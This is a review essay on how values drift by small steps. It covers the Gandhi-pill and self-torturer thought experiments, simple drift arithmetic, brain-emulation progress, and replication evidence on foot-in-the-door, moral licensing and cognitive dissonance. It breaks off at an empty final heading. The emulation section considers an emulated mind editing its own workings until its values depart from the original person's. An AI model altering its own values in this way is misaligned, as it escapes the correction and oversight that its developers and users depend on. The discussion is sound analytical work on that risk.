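# Small steps and changed values: human evidence on gradual commitment, and what it implies for an emulated mind that edits itself

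## What does it mean for values to drift by small steps?

Value drift is a change over time in what an agent cares about, which its earlier self did not choose as a whole. Psychologists have studied related behaviour in people for decades, such as compliance that grows from one request to the next, continued spending on failing projects, small lies that lead to larger ones, and recruitment into cults and violent movements. The same worry applies to emulations (or uploads), which nobody has built. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. If it had access to its own workings, it could alter them a little at a time, approving of each alteration, and perhaps end up with values the original person would have rejected.

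The usual illustration is a story about Gandhi. In an early version, *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), posted to the forum LessWrong, he is offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values alone. He refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self cannot stomach. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, divides the change into small steps. Gandhi turns down the whole pill even for a million dollars, but is then offered a million dollars for a pill that makes him just 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, since a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist and the money could save lives if he gave it to charity, and then he receives the same offer again.

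Alexander adds the rule that every version of Gandhi can tolerate a successor up to 5 points worse than himself. The original plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But the Gandhi at 95 decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so 90 looks as tolerable to him as 95 looked to the original. He takes five more, and so does the Gandhi at 90. After twenty rounds of five pills, Gandhi has fallen from 100 to 0, has gained a hundred million dollars and is murdering people in Delhi, even though no version of him accepted a loss of more than 5 points.

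The result depends on measuring each step in points of the original reluctance. If each Gandhi instead gave up 5% of whatever reluctance his predecessor had left, the decline would slow, but nothing in the rule would stop it. About 36% of the original amount would remain after twenty rounds, and it would take ninety rounds to fall below 1%.

Refusing even the first pill seems odd, since it means turning down a free million dollars to avoid a tiny change in oneself. Alexander recommends a fence. The original Gandhi swears to take only five pills, or he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The line at 95 is arbitrary, but it works because Gandhi has committed to treating it as special. Alexander also points out that the Gandhi at 95 is eager to set a fence of his own at 90. An oath depends on a later self who may no longer care about it.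 The friend is more likely to enforce the limit, because the friend has not been taking the pills.

### The arithmetic

In a simple model, an agent's values are a point on a line, and the agent accepts any step that moves the point by no more than e. This is comparison with the last step, because the agent judges each change only against the state just before it and never against the starting point. After n steps, its values can therefore be as far as n × e from where they began, and they will be exactly that far if every step is full size and in the same direction.

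If a coin toss decides the direction of each step, most of the steps cancel. The variances of independent steps add up, so the variance after n steps of size e is n × e². The typical distance from the start (the root mean square) is the square root of that variance, e × √n.

Comparison with the start means judging a change against the state before the first step. If the agent adds this as a further test, it also rejects any step that would take it more than some fixed distance D from that state. It then stays within D no matter how large the number of steps, n, becomes.

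| How the agent judges steps | Distance from the start after n steps | With e = 1 and n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the last step only; all steps in one direction | up to n × e | up to 100 |
| Against the last step only; directions random | typically about e × √n | about 10 |
| Against the last step and the start | never more than D | never more than 5, if D = 5 |

The top row shows Gandhi's hundred pills. The net movement is 100 rather than 10 because every step goes the same way. In the story, whoever is paying sets that direction, and nobody pays Gandhi to become more peaceful. Even a weak push can move values a long way if it lasts. Suppose that 55 steps in every hundred go one way and 45 the other. After 100 steps the average net movement is 10, no more than the random scatter. After 10,000 steps it is 1,000, against a scatter of 100. So in a real case we can't tell much from the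 size of the steps alone. We also need to know whether something, such as a recruiter, a salary or a wish to look consistent, keeps pushing the same way.

All this is arithmetic rather than experimental evidence, and it rests on assumptions that may not hold for real minds. Values do not lie on a single line with a fixed unit. The bounds carry over to many dimensions, given some measure of distance, but choosing that measure requires a judgement about which changes matter. The model also holds e constant. If each version of the agent tolerated only half the change that its predecessor did, the total could never exceed 2e, however many steps there were. If tolerance grew with each step, the drift would speed up. The coin-toss case also assumes that the steps are independent, but a person who has just said yes may be more likely to say yes again.

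The bottom row has the hardest assumption to meet. A limit on distance from the start requires a faithful record of the start and an evaluator (the part of a mind that judges whether a proposed change is acceptable) that keeps enforcing the old limit after other parts of the mind have changed. Gandhi lacks the second. At 95 he remembers well what he was like at 100, but he now finds that earlier self a little self-righteous.

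### Three patterns that look alike from outside

A series of small steps can lead someone to do what they would once have refused, and their behavior may look the same whether or not their values changed.

Sometimes conduct changes while values stay fixed. Alexander gives an example of this too, though he uses it to make a point about coalitions. A Zoroastrian lives in a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population. The other 49% are atheists who hate religion. He dislikes the Taoists and goes along with a ban on them, then does the same with the Sikhs and the Jains. The believers who are still free now make up 48% of the population, so the atheists outnumber them and can ban Zoroastrianism next. The man's values haven't changed, but he no longer has enough allies to refuse.

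Alexander's other example is a man playing a computer game who means to stop at midnight but keeps allowing himself ten more minutes until sunrise. Alexander calls this pretty much the same process as the pills, with time in place of the drug. The resemblance seems weaker than he suggests, because the player regrets his choices and Gandhi at 0 does not. Each time the player chooses, he prefers ten more minutes of play to sleep, but by morning he wishes he had gone to bed.

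In another pattern, values also stay fixed, but the person cannot feel the difference that any one step makes. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the standard case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), which describes a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body. According to a blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel identical, but distant ones feel different, and some are excruciating. Once a week the man may compare all the settings, but he must then return to his own and decide whether to go up by one. Each step up is permanent and earns him money, $10,000 according to *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), a seminar report in the student newspaper The Varsity.

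In Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man is offered ten thousand dollars each week to turn up a pain device by one setting, a change he cannot feel. Each offer looks excellent, but if he always accepts, then after a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, he has ten million dollars and is in agony, a combination he would have turned down at the outset. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) explains that his preferences are not transitive. He may prefer setting 51 to 4, and 103 to 51, without preferring 103 to 4. Quinn thought that most people resemble this man in some part of their lives, such as eating, smoking or idleness. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes the general form as repeated acts that each do insubstantial harm but together do significant harm.

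Philosophers disagree about what should make the man stop. Quinn argued that the man should choose a tolerable setting in advance and stick to it, much as Gandhi should with his fence. Critics object that when he reaches that setting, he still prefers the next one and can still have it. On the prevailing account of practical rationality, passing up what one prefers all things considered is a mistake. Quinn's defenders therefore have to explain why the man should follow his earlier plan rather than his current preference.

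The self-torturer compares his state with the start, and can do so every week by feeling what setting 0 is like. He keeps climbing because each choice is between two neighbouring settings. This matters for the step model because knowing how far he has come does not help unless it can stop him from taking the next step.

The pills fit a different pattern, in which each step changes the values a person uses to judge the next one. To tell whether a real slippery slope is of this kind, Alexander proposes checking whether, each time people change the rules, they also change their opinion about how the rules should be changed. The Zoroastrian and the self-torturer fail this test, and strictly speaking theirs are not cases of value drift, however badly things end for them. Gandhi's earlier self chose the whole descent to 95, so that is not drift either, and the drift begins with the sixth pill.

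A rough way to tell the patterns apart is to ask people at the end of the series what they think of their position. The self-torturer would condemn his, while Gandhi would defend his. This check can fail in humans, because they can talk themselves into approving of what they have already done. Much of the psychological evidence also records what people did but not what they valued before and after. Greater compliance after a small request shows that conduct has changed, but separate evidence is needed to show that values have changed too.

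Value drift is not necessarily bad. In the same post as his one-pill Gandhi, erratio describes Charlie, who is severely depressed and believes that life is meaningless. Charlie refuses a cure because he thinks it would leave his future self deluded. He objects for the same kind of reason as Gandhi, yet most people want Gandhi to refuse the pill and Charlie to accept the cure. The earlier self's rejection of a change shows that it conflicts with the earlier values, but not whether those values were worth keeping.

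### Emulations and their present state

Self-modification is a mind changing its own workings, including the parts that produce its preferences. People do this clumsily and indirectly, through habits, drugs or the company they keep. An emulation's synapses would be numbers in a computer's memory, and if it had permission to edit them, it would have something close to Alexander's pills, in any dose. Theorists have proved that some idealised agents would keep their goals through such edits, but it is not obvious that a copied human brain is that kind of agent.

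Emulation may be a safer route to advanced AI because the resulting system would start with a human being's values, whereas a system built by machine learning has to acquire them in training. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the motives for the work, since an architecture that mirrors the human one might make it easier to align a machine's behaviour with human values. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate path to general AI with different technical bottlenecks, so progress or stagnation in deep learning need not affect it equally. The safety argument holds only if the copy is faithful at the start and stays faithful. Accurate scanning helps meet the first condition. Value drift threatens the second, as would an error in the model's rules for how synapses change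 with experience, because a copy with that error might talk and remember exactly as the original did but learn differently from later experience.

Researchers distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means that work, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

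By that standard nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. Human checkers had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. No team had recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at single-neuron resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in *C. elegans*, a worm with some 300 neurons.

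Size is now less of an obstacle to emulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, matching the human brain, on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived its structure from magnetic resonance imaging, which is far too coarse to show individual synapses, so the network doesn't reproduce any particular person's wiring or, presumably, their values.

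The real wiring comes from flies. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), published in September 2026, announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, and said that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Claims about flies have gone further than the work supports. In March of that year the chief executive of a start-up, Eon Systems, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, based on a video in which a virtual fly walks, grooms itself and eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply on LessWrong, pointed out that the virtual body already contained trained controllers for walking and grooming, and that replacing the brain with a short script of if-then rules would have produced much the same video. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more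 careful than the announcement and acknowledged that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes were largely missing. Those omissions matter here because a model that cannot learn can hardly drift.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most informative fly model so far. The researchers turned one fly's wiring into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, without fitting anything to behaviour, and put it in a simulated body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, but 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connect to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections. The wiring evidently carries much of the information needed for behaviour, but not all of it. Of 15 pathways with a known role in living flies, seven met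 the criteria that the team had written down beforehand.

Minnick and colleagues also changed what their fly seeks. While it foraged, they weakened the output synapses of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, under a rule that imitates the action of dopamine. The fly began to turn away from an odour it had been approaching. With the wiring exactly as mapped, though, training on one odour weakened the response to a different odour just as much. The effect became specific to the trained odour only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. A fly has very few preferences, and the experimenters, not the fly, chose to reverse this one. The result still illustrates the practical problem, because a copy with almost the right wiring learned the wrong thing from its experience until someone corrected it by hand.

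Forecasts put the emulation of a human brain decades away, with wide uncertainty. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in perhaps a few decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for the field, put the chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 at about 50%. Until a human emulation exists, researchers can measure this kind of gradual change only in biological minds, and nearly all the relevant experiments are on people.

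## Does agreeing to a small request lead people to agree to a large one?

Psychologists have mostly studied gradual commitment in its shortest form, a small request followed by a large one. People are more likely to comply with the large request after the small one, which is called the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser made the effect famous in *Compliance without pressure* (1966) with two experiments on residents of Palo Alto, California.

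### The home visit and the lawn sign

For one experiment, the researchers picked 156 housewives at random from the telephone directory. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked one group to answer a survey about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. A second group heard the same request, but the caller told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents. A third group heard a description of the organisation and its survey, with no request. Three days later the researchers rang all three groups and a control group they had not contacted before, and asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

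In the other experiment, researchers visited every third or fourth home on blocks in several neighbourhoods. They asked residents either to display a sign three inches square or to sign a petition to California's US senators, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each household had heard, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the front of the house.

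| Large request | What the researchers had done earlier | Share of the group that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit | Asked for survey answers, then put the questions | 52.8% |
| Home visit | Asked for survey answers, but put no questions | 33.3% |
| Home visit | Described the survey without asking for anything | 27.8% |
| Home visit | Nothing | 22% |
| Lawn sign | Asked residents to display a small safe-driving sign | 76% |
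| Lawn sign | Made one of the other three small requests | 47% |
| Lawn sign | Nothing | under 20% |

In the lawn-sign experiment, Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had approached, whether or not the person agreed to the small request. They reported that agreement to the small request was much the same in every group, but not how high it was. The experiment therefore shows what happens after people receive a small request, and Freedman and Fraser themselves wrote that "simply having the first request" tends to increase later compliance. Textbooks usually describe the result as the behaviour of people who had agreed to the small request, but *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on Macmillan Learning's psychology blog, points out that the original paper does not support this.

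In the home-visit experiment, about two thirds of the women asked to do the survey agreed, and none of those who refused later agreed to the visit. The 52.8% who agreed to the visit therefore all came from the women who had agreed to the survey, and made up about 79% of them. The fair comparison with the control group's 22% is still 53%, because random assignment makes the whole groups alike, whereas women who agree to a survey are probably more obliging than average to begin with. The increase must have come from women who had agreed to the survey, but nobody can check whether the same was true for the lawn sign.

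Agreeing to the survey had little effect on its own. The gap between the women who only agreed to it and the control group was a handful of people. The lawn-sign study was also small, with 112 people across five groups. The researchers assigned whole blocks to each condition, so some of the difference could reflect similarities between neighbours.

Neither experiment resembles Gandhi's series of pills, because the second request was much larger than the first. A resident who compared a three-inch square sign with one that hides the house would have noticed the difference, so the effect cannot come from comparing each request with the last. The usual explanation is self-perception, in which people infer from the small favour that they are the kind of person who helps.

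### How large is the effect?

Nobody has reproduced results as strong as the originals. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell over the decade. The failure may have more to do with the large request than with the psychology, since the technique's effect is hard to detect if almost nobody will let a group of unfamiliar men into the house.

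Support for the effect is stronger in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. The earliest, by Beaman and colleagues in 1983, covered fifteen years of experiments. It is one of five published by 2005 that Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, cite as finding that people tend to behave consistently from one request to the next.

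A year after Beaman's review, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at .17, even under the best conditions. They found the effect only when the request served a cause that benefits others. With groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 means a gap of about 17 percentage points when roughly half of all participants agree, and a smaller gap when fewer agree. In Freedman and Fraser's home-visit experiment, where 22% of women agreed without an earlier call, an effect of that size would raise agreement to about 38%. Freedman and Fraser observed 53%, which corresponds to a correlation of about .32. Their result for the matching lawn sign corresponds to at least .56.

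Ferguson and colleagues reviewed a wider set of experiments in which people do, recall or imagine something good and then face another moral choice. Their main analysis covers 217 effect sizes and 31,242 participants. Only the foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, which supplied 37 of the effect sizes, reliably showed one good act leading to another. The average effect in those studies was g = −0.44, a difference between groups of 0.44 standard deviations, where the negative sign means that people acted consistently.

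For a yes-or-no outcome, multiplying the size of g by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives the approximate natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Here that is 0.80, which means the earlier request multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.2. If a third of people would agree anyway, about 53% would agree after the small request. The 95% confidence interval for g, from −0.59 to −0.29, gives a range of 46% to 59%. An early experiment, Snyder and Cunningham's *To comply or not comply* (1975), found a very similar difference. Of the people who got no earlier call, 33% agreed to answer a 30-question telephone survey, compared with 52% of those first asked to answer eight questions.

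These averages may be too high. The foot-in-the-door experiments in the 2024 analysis were small, with a median of 74 participants, and Ferguson and colleagues obtained no unpublished ones, though they did obtain unpublished studies of other kinds. One of their statistical tests suggested that null results were missing, but another did not. They also included only experiments that measured both acts in a single session, which excluded both Palo Alto experiments. Their average therefore does not show how long the effect lasts. The evidence that it can last comes from older work, including the two-week gap before the lawn-sign request and the finding by Dillard and colleagues that delay made no difference.

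None of the foot-in-the-door experiments appears to have had a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed publicly beforehand, by October 2026. Such a replication would settle more than another average of old studies. The reverse technique, called door-in-the-face, has fared better in a direct replication. The requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then makes a smaller request. Researchers asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the original questions 45 years after the first study and found almost the same pattern, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They attributed the effect to reciprocity, because people feel they should return a concession.

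### What strengthens, cancels or reverses it

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that several processes operate at once in these experiments. Self-perception and commitment can raise compliance, while reactance, the urge to resist pressure, can lower it, so the result depends on who asks, when and on what terms.

One such detail is whether the same person makes both requests. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a different one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. People were more likely to comply than a control group that never received the small request, except when the same person made the larger request immediately, which made them less likely to comply. This suggests that a recruiter using small steps should wait before making the larger request or have a colleague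 make it.

Paying people to agree to the small request weakens the effect. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, gave some people a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness. Two days later, these people were less likely than unpaid signers to agree to work on a canned food drive. They were also less likely to describe themselves as altruistic, presumably because they attributed their signature to the dollar. If so, Gandhi should learn little about his character from accepting each pill for money.

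Refusing one request can also make people less likely to agree to the next. Snyder and Cunningham asked another group to answer fifty questions, expecting them to decline. When a different organisation later asked these people to answer thirty, only 22% agreed, compared with 33% of the control group. Dolinski (2009) found that people ordinarily face several requests a day, granting some and rejecting others, and he considers this a serious problem for the self-perception account. If agreeing to one small request can change a person's self-image for two weeks, it is not obvious why their answers to a dozen other requests in that time do not undo the change.

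The evidence on the size of the first request conflicts. Self-perception theory predicts that a more demanding favour has more influence, because it reveals more about the person who does it. Burger found this pattern in his review, but Dillard and colleagues had not, and they judged the theory seriously flawed. If Burger is right, steps too small to notice would have little effect through self-perception, even if many of them could add up to a large change.

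### Moral licensing, the opposite tendency

Moral licensing is feeling free to behave worse after having behaved well. In the standard demonstration, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These participants were then more likely than others to favour a white or a male candidate in an imaginary hiring decision. If moral licensing were common, it would work against the foot-in-the-door effect, because each good deed would make the next one less likely.

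The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than its reputation suggests. When many laboratories jointly repeated one of Monin and Miller's studies with more than 3,000 participants, the effect shrank from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues also list three well-known licensing experiments that failed to replicate. In one of those replications, people who had recalled a good deed gave more to charity than those who had recalled a bad or neutral one, which is consistency rather than licensing. Two earlier meta-analyses had found a moderate effect, but they included only studies in which researchers had predicted licensing.

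In the 2024 analysis, licensing appeared only where the later act was bad, such as cheating, and the average effect there was g = 0.25. Correcting for missing studies reduced that to about zero. Ferguson and colleagues do not treat the corrected figures as the true effect, but they advise assuming it is smaller than 0.25.

Their analysis included 109 effect sizes from outside the foot-in-the-door literature, which measured whether doing one good act made people more or less likely to do another. The average was close to zero. If small good deeds generally made people see themselves as more helpful, and that view guided what they did next, these studies should also have found that one good act made another somewhat more likely. This effect appears only when someone asks for help and then asks for more, which suggests that the request itself matters, perhaps by creating a sense of commitment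 to the cause. Publication habits could also explain some of the difference. Before 2001, a foot-in-the-door experiment that found licensing would have looked like a failure, and researchers might never have published it.

### From two requests to a long series

Most of these experiments stop at the second request, so they provide very little evidence about a tenth or a hundredth. If every yes multiplied the odds of the next by 2.2, a person with a one-in-three chance of granting the first request would have about an 85% chance of granting the fourth after three acceptances. This assumes that the boost stays the same and the requests don't get harder. The boost might fade after the first yes, or reactance might build as the person starts to feel used.

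The favours are also mostly harmless, such as giving directions, wearing a charity's button or answering a survey. Between a fifth and a third of people in the control groups agreed to some of the larger requests without any preparation, so these were not acts that nearly everyone would reject on principle. Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks rose in small increments, are a rare case of a long series of steps leading to something harmful. Ferguson and colleagues separately analysed 132 effect sizes from experiments that began with a bad act, and found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another within the same session. If anything, people were more likely to do something good afterwards.

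Most importantly, these studies usually record only whether people agreed to the request. Burger and Caldwell also asked people how they saw themselves, which is unusual, but even a self-description doesn't directly measure what a person cares about.

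## Do people's values change to fit what they have already done?

Small steps can produce value drift only if taking a step changes the person who takes it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by getting people to act against their opinions and then asking their opinions again.

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They can't undo the action, so they ease the discomfort by changing the belief. Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that the same change can happen without discomfort, because people infer their attitudes from their own actions, much as an onlooker would. This process, called self-perception, is also the usual explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect.

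The two accounts often lead to the same prediction. Suppose someone is paid to praise a dull task. For Festinger, a large payment justifies the lie and leaves little conflict to resolve. For Bem, it explains the praise, so the person learns little about what he thinks. Either way, his opinion should change more when the payment is small. But only Festinger's account, in which dissonance causes the change, predicts that people will feel uneasy while acting against their views and will change their opinions less when they can blame the unease on something else.

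Dissonance arises only when a person notices a conflict, so gradual change may cause little of it if each step looks acceptable from the one before. Self-perception could change values even when an act seems unobjectionable, though perhaps not when the act is very small.

### From twenty dollars to tuition fees

In *Cognitive consequences of forced compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had students do a long, boring task, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20. Psychologists call this method induced compliance. Because the payment effect had other possible explanations, later researchers usually varied choice instead. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, and either gave them no choice or reminded them that they could refuse. Dissonance researchers expected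 more attitude change from people who felt free to refuse, because people with no choice can blame the experimenter for the essay.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest dissonance experiment to date, a preregistered replication in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. It was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who asked 30 students, ten per group, to write about banning alcohol on campus and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance studies found much smaller average effects, 0.81 and 0.51.

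Most of the laboratories surveyed the students' opinions at least a week before the experiment. On the day, each student read that a university committee was considering an unpopular policy. At all but two universities, the policy was a large rise in tuition fees. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the policy. The experimenter simply told the low-choice group to begin. The high-choice group was told that taking part was voluntary, agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group was also told that taking part was voluntary, but wrote about other topics that future committees might examine. Straight afterwards, all three groups rated the policy from 1 to 9.

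| Average rating | Essay in favour, high choice | Essay in favour, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Reminding students that they had a choice made them feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The 95% confidence intervals make it unlikely that choice added more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Writing in favour of the policy did have an effect. Students in the high-choice group ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote the neutral essay, or 0.31 when measured as change since the earlier survey. The neutral group's support also rose by about half a point. Without that group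 for comparison, the essay's effect would have appeared to be a full point, roughly twice its real size.

In their main analysis, Vaidis and colleagues also included students who refused to write the essay or argued the wrong side. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people, who could make up around a fifth of a group. They probably hold the strongest opinions, so leaving them out makes the rest look easier to persuade. Here, leaving them out did not change the pattern of results.

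The failure to find an effect of choice is a problem for Bem as well as for Festinger's followers, because on his account a student who is told to write an essay should learn little about his own opinions from writing it. Students who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, which Vaidis and colleagues take as evidence against self-perception. But within the high-choice group, those who felt worst ended up least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change. The students reported these feelings only after rating the policy, though, so a change of attitude might already have relieved some of the discomfort.

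A simpler possibility is that the students persuaded themselves. They had spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and they may have found some of them convincing. This would explain why choice made no difference. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule it out, although they point out that self-persuasion does not require the discomfort the students reported. If the students did persuade themselves, the arguments changed their attitudes, and complying may have had no effect of its own. Someone who took a small step without arguing for it might then not change at all.

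### What dissonance researchers replied

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the low-choice group still felt they had some choice. Their average rating of how free they felt was close to the middle of the scale, so they may have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice group. That would explain why both groups' attitudes changed by the same amount.

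In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team by comparing the ratings with those from 61 earlier studies. The low-choice group had indeed felt freer than most earlier low-choice groups. But in nine of the earlier studies, low-choice participants had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance. The disagreement partly depends on how feeling free to choose affects attitudes. If the effect grows steadily with the feeling of freedom, a two-point gap on a nine-point scale should have produced some difference in attitudes, but it might not have if people only need to feel free beyond some threshold. Dissonance researchers have never settled which is right.

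Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the replication's data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, using students' reports of how free they felt. Students who had written against their own view shifted towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom. This supports the original theory, but it is a correlation, since nobody assigned the students to feel free. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions might both resent the task and resist changing their minds. They also point out that students in the neutral group changed less if they felt freer, which the theory doesn't explain.

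Other objections concern the conditions of the experiment. Students wore masks during the pandemic and might have blamed their discomfort on the masks, or a short task before the essay might have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a brief earlier task can remove the effect, the effect should rarely appear in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with something beforehand. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to claims that dissonance can reshape a person over years.

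The older evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier experiments that used the essay task and varied choice. None was preregistered, and the median group had 13.5 people. An experiment needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (0.43 standard deviations). With 13 or 14, the chance is roughly 20%. A long run of positive results from such small studies suggests either that the true effect is very large, which the replication makes hard to believe, or that many failures went unpublished.

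The Harmon-Joneses also defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post for Psychology Today. They question the choice to replicate a 1983 article in which only one of two experiments produced the attitude change, and they warn that researchers who expect a null result can unintentionally produce one. Experimenters in the replication knew which students had a choice, so bias is possible. However, several of the laboratories had found the effect in earlier work, and the results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

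### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous evidence for dissonance comes from the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand as she wrote. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Lillian Laughead and her husband Charles, a doctor who lost his job at a university health centre for promoting the prophecy. Festinger, his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

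Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message, which said God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had been turning most reporters away, now contacted the press themselves. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Riecken and Schachter argued that committed believers who have each other's support respond to disproof by holding on to the belief and seeking converts, because converts reassure them that they were right.

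Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, challenges this account using Festinger's own papers, some of them newly unsealed. He shows that the group was recruiting long before the prophecy failed. In the spring of 1954 Martin reported messages from aliens telling her to spread the news. In August Charles Laughead sent editors a letter about the prophecy. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently nobody published it, but a magazine did in September. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book treats that conversation as part of a period of little recruiting, but presents a similar one with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting. Some of Kelly's other examples also date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier expected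 time, so a defender of the book could call them responses to disappointment. The letters and messages from the spring and summer are harder to explain that way.

The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead spoke about all he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the world being spared. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove all of this. That may go slightly too far, since Martin had already offered one explanation before Riecken intervened, but nobody can now know what the group would have done without him.

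Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. None of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prophecy. Kelly takes this as evidence that they gave up the belief, and he is probably right about the flood. But Martin didn't admit a mistake when she said she hadn't really expected a saucer, and her claim looks rather like the self-justification that Festinger had in mind. She and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space, the belief behind the prophecy.

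Later studies give little support to the claim that believers seek converts after a prophecy fails. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start seeking converts, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered after failed predictions. Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies, but both counted Martin's group as a survivor, and groups that collapse are harder for scholars to find.

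The Harmon-Joneses' post also discusses the cult study, but in reply to a New Yorker article, not to Kelly. They argue that the theory does not imply that belief always grows stronger after disproof or stays stronger for long, and that controlled experiments have since provided better evidence. Their main example is a 1975 study of Christians who read an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed stronger faith in his divinity. But the experimenter could not assign readers to believe the article, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with.

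### How large is the change, and does it last?

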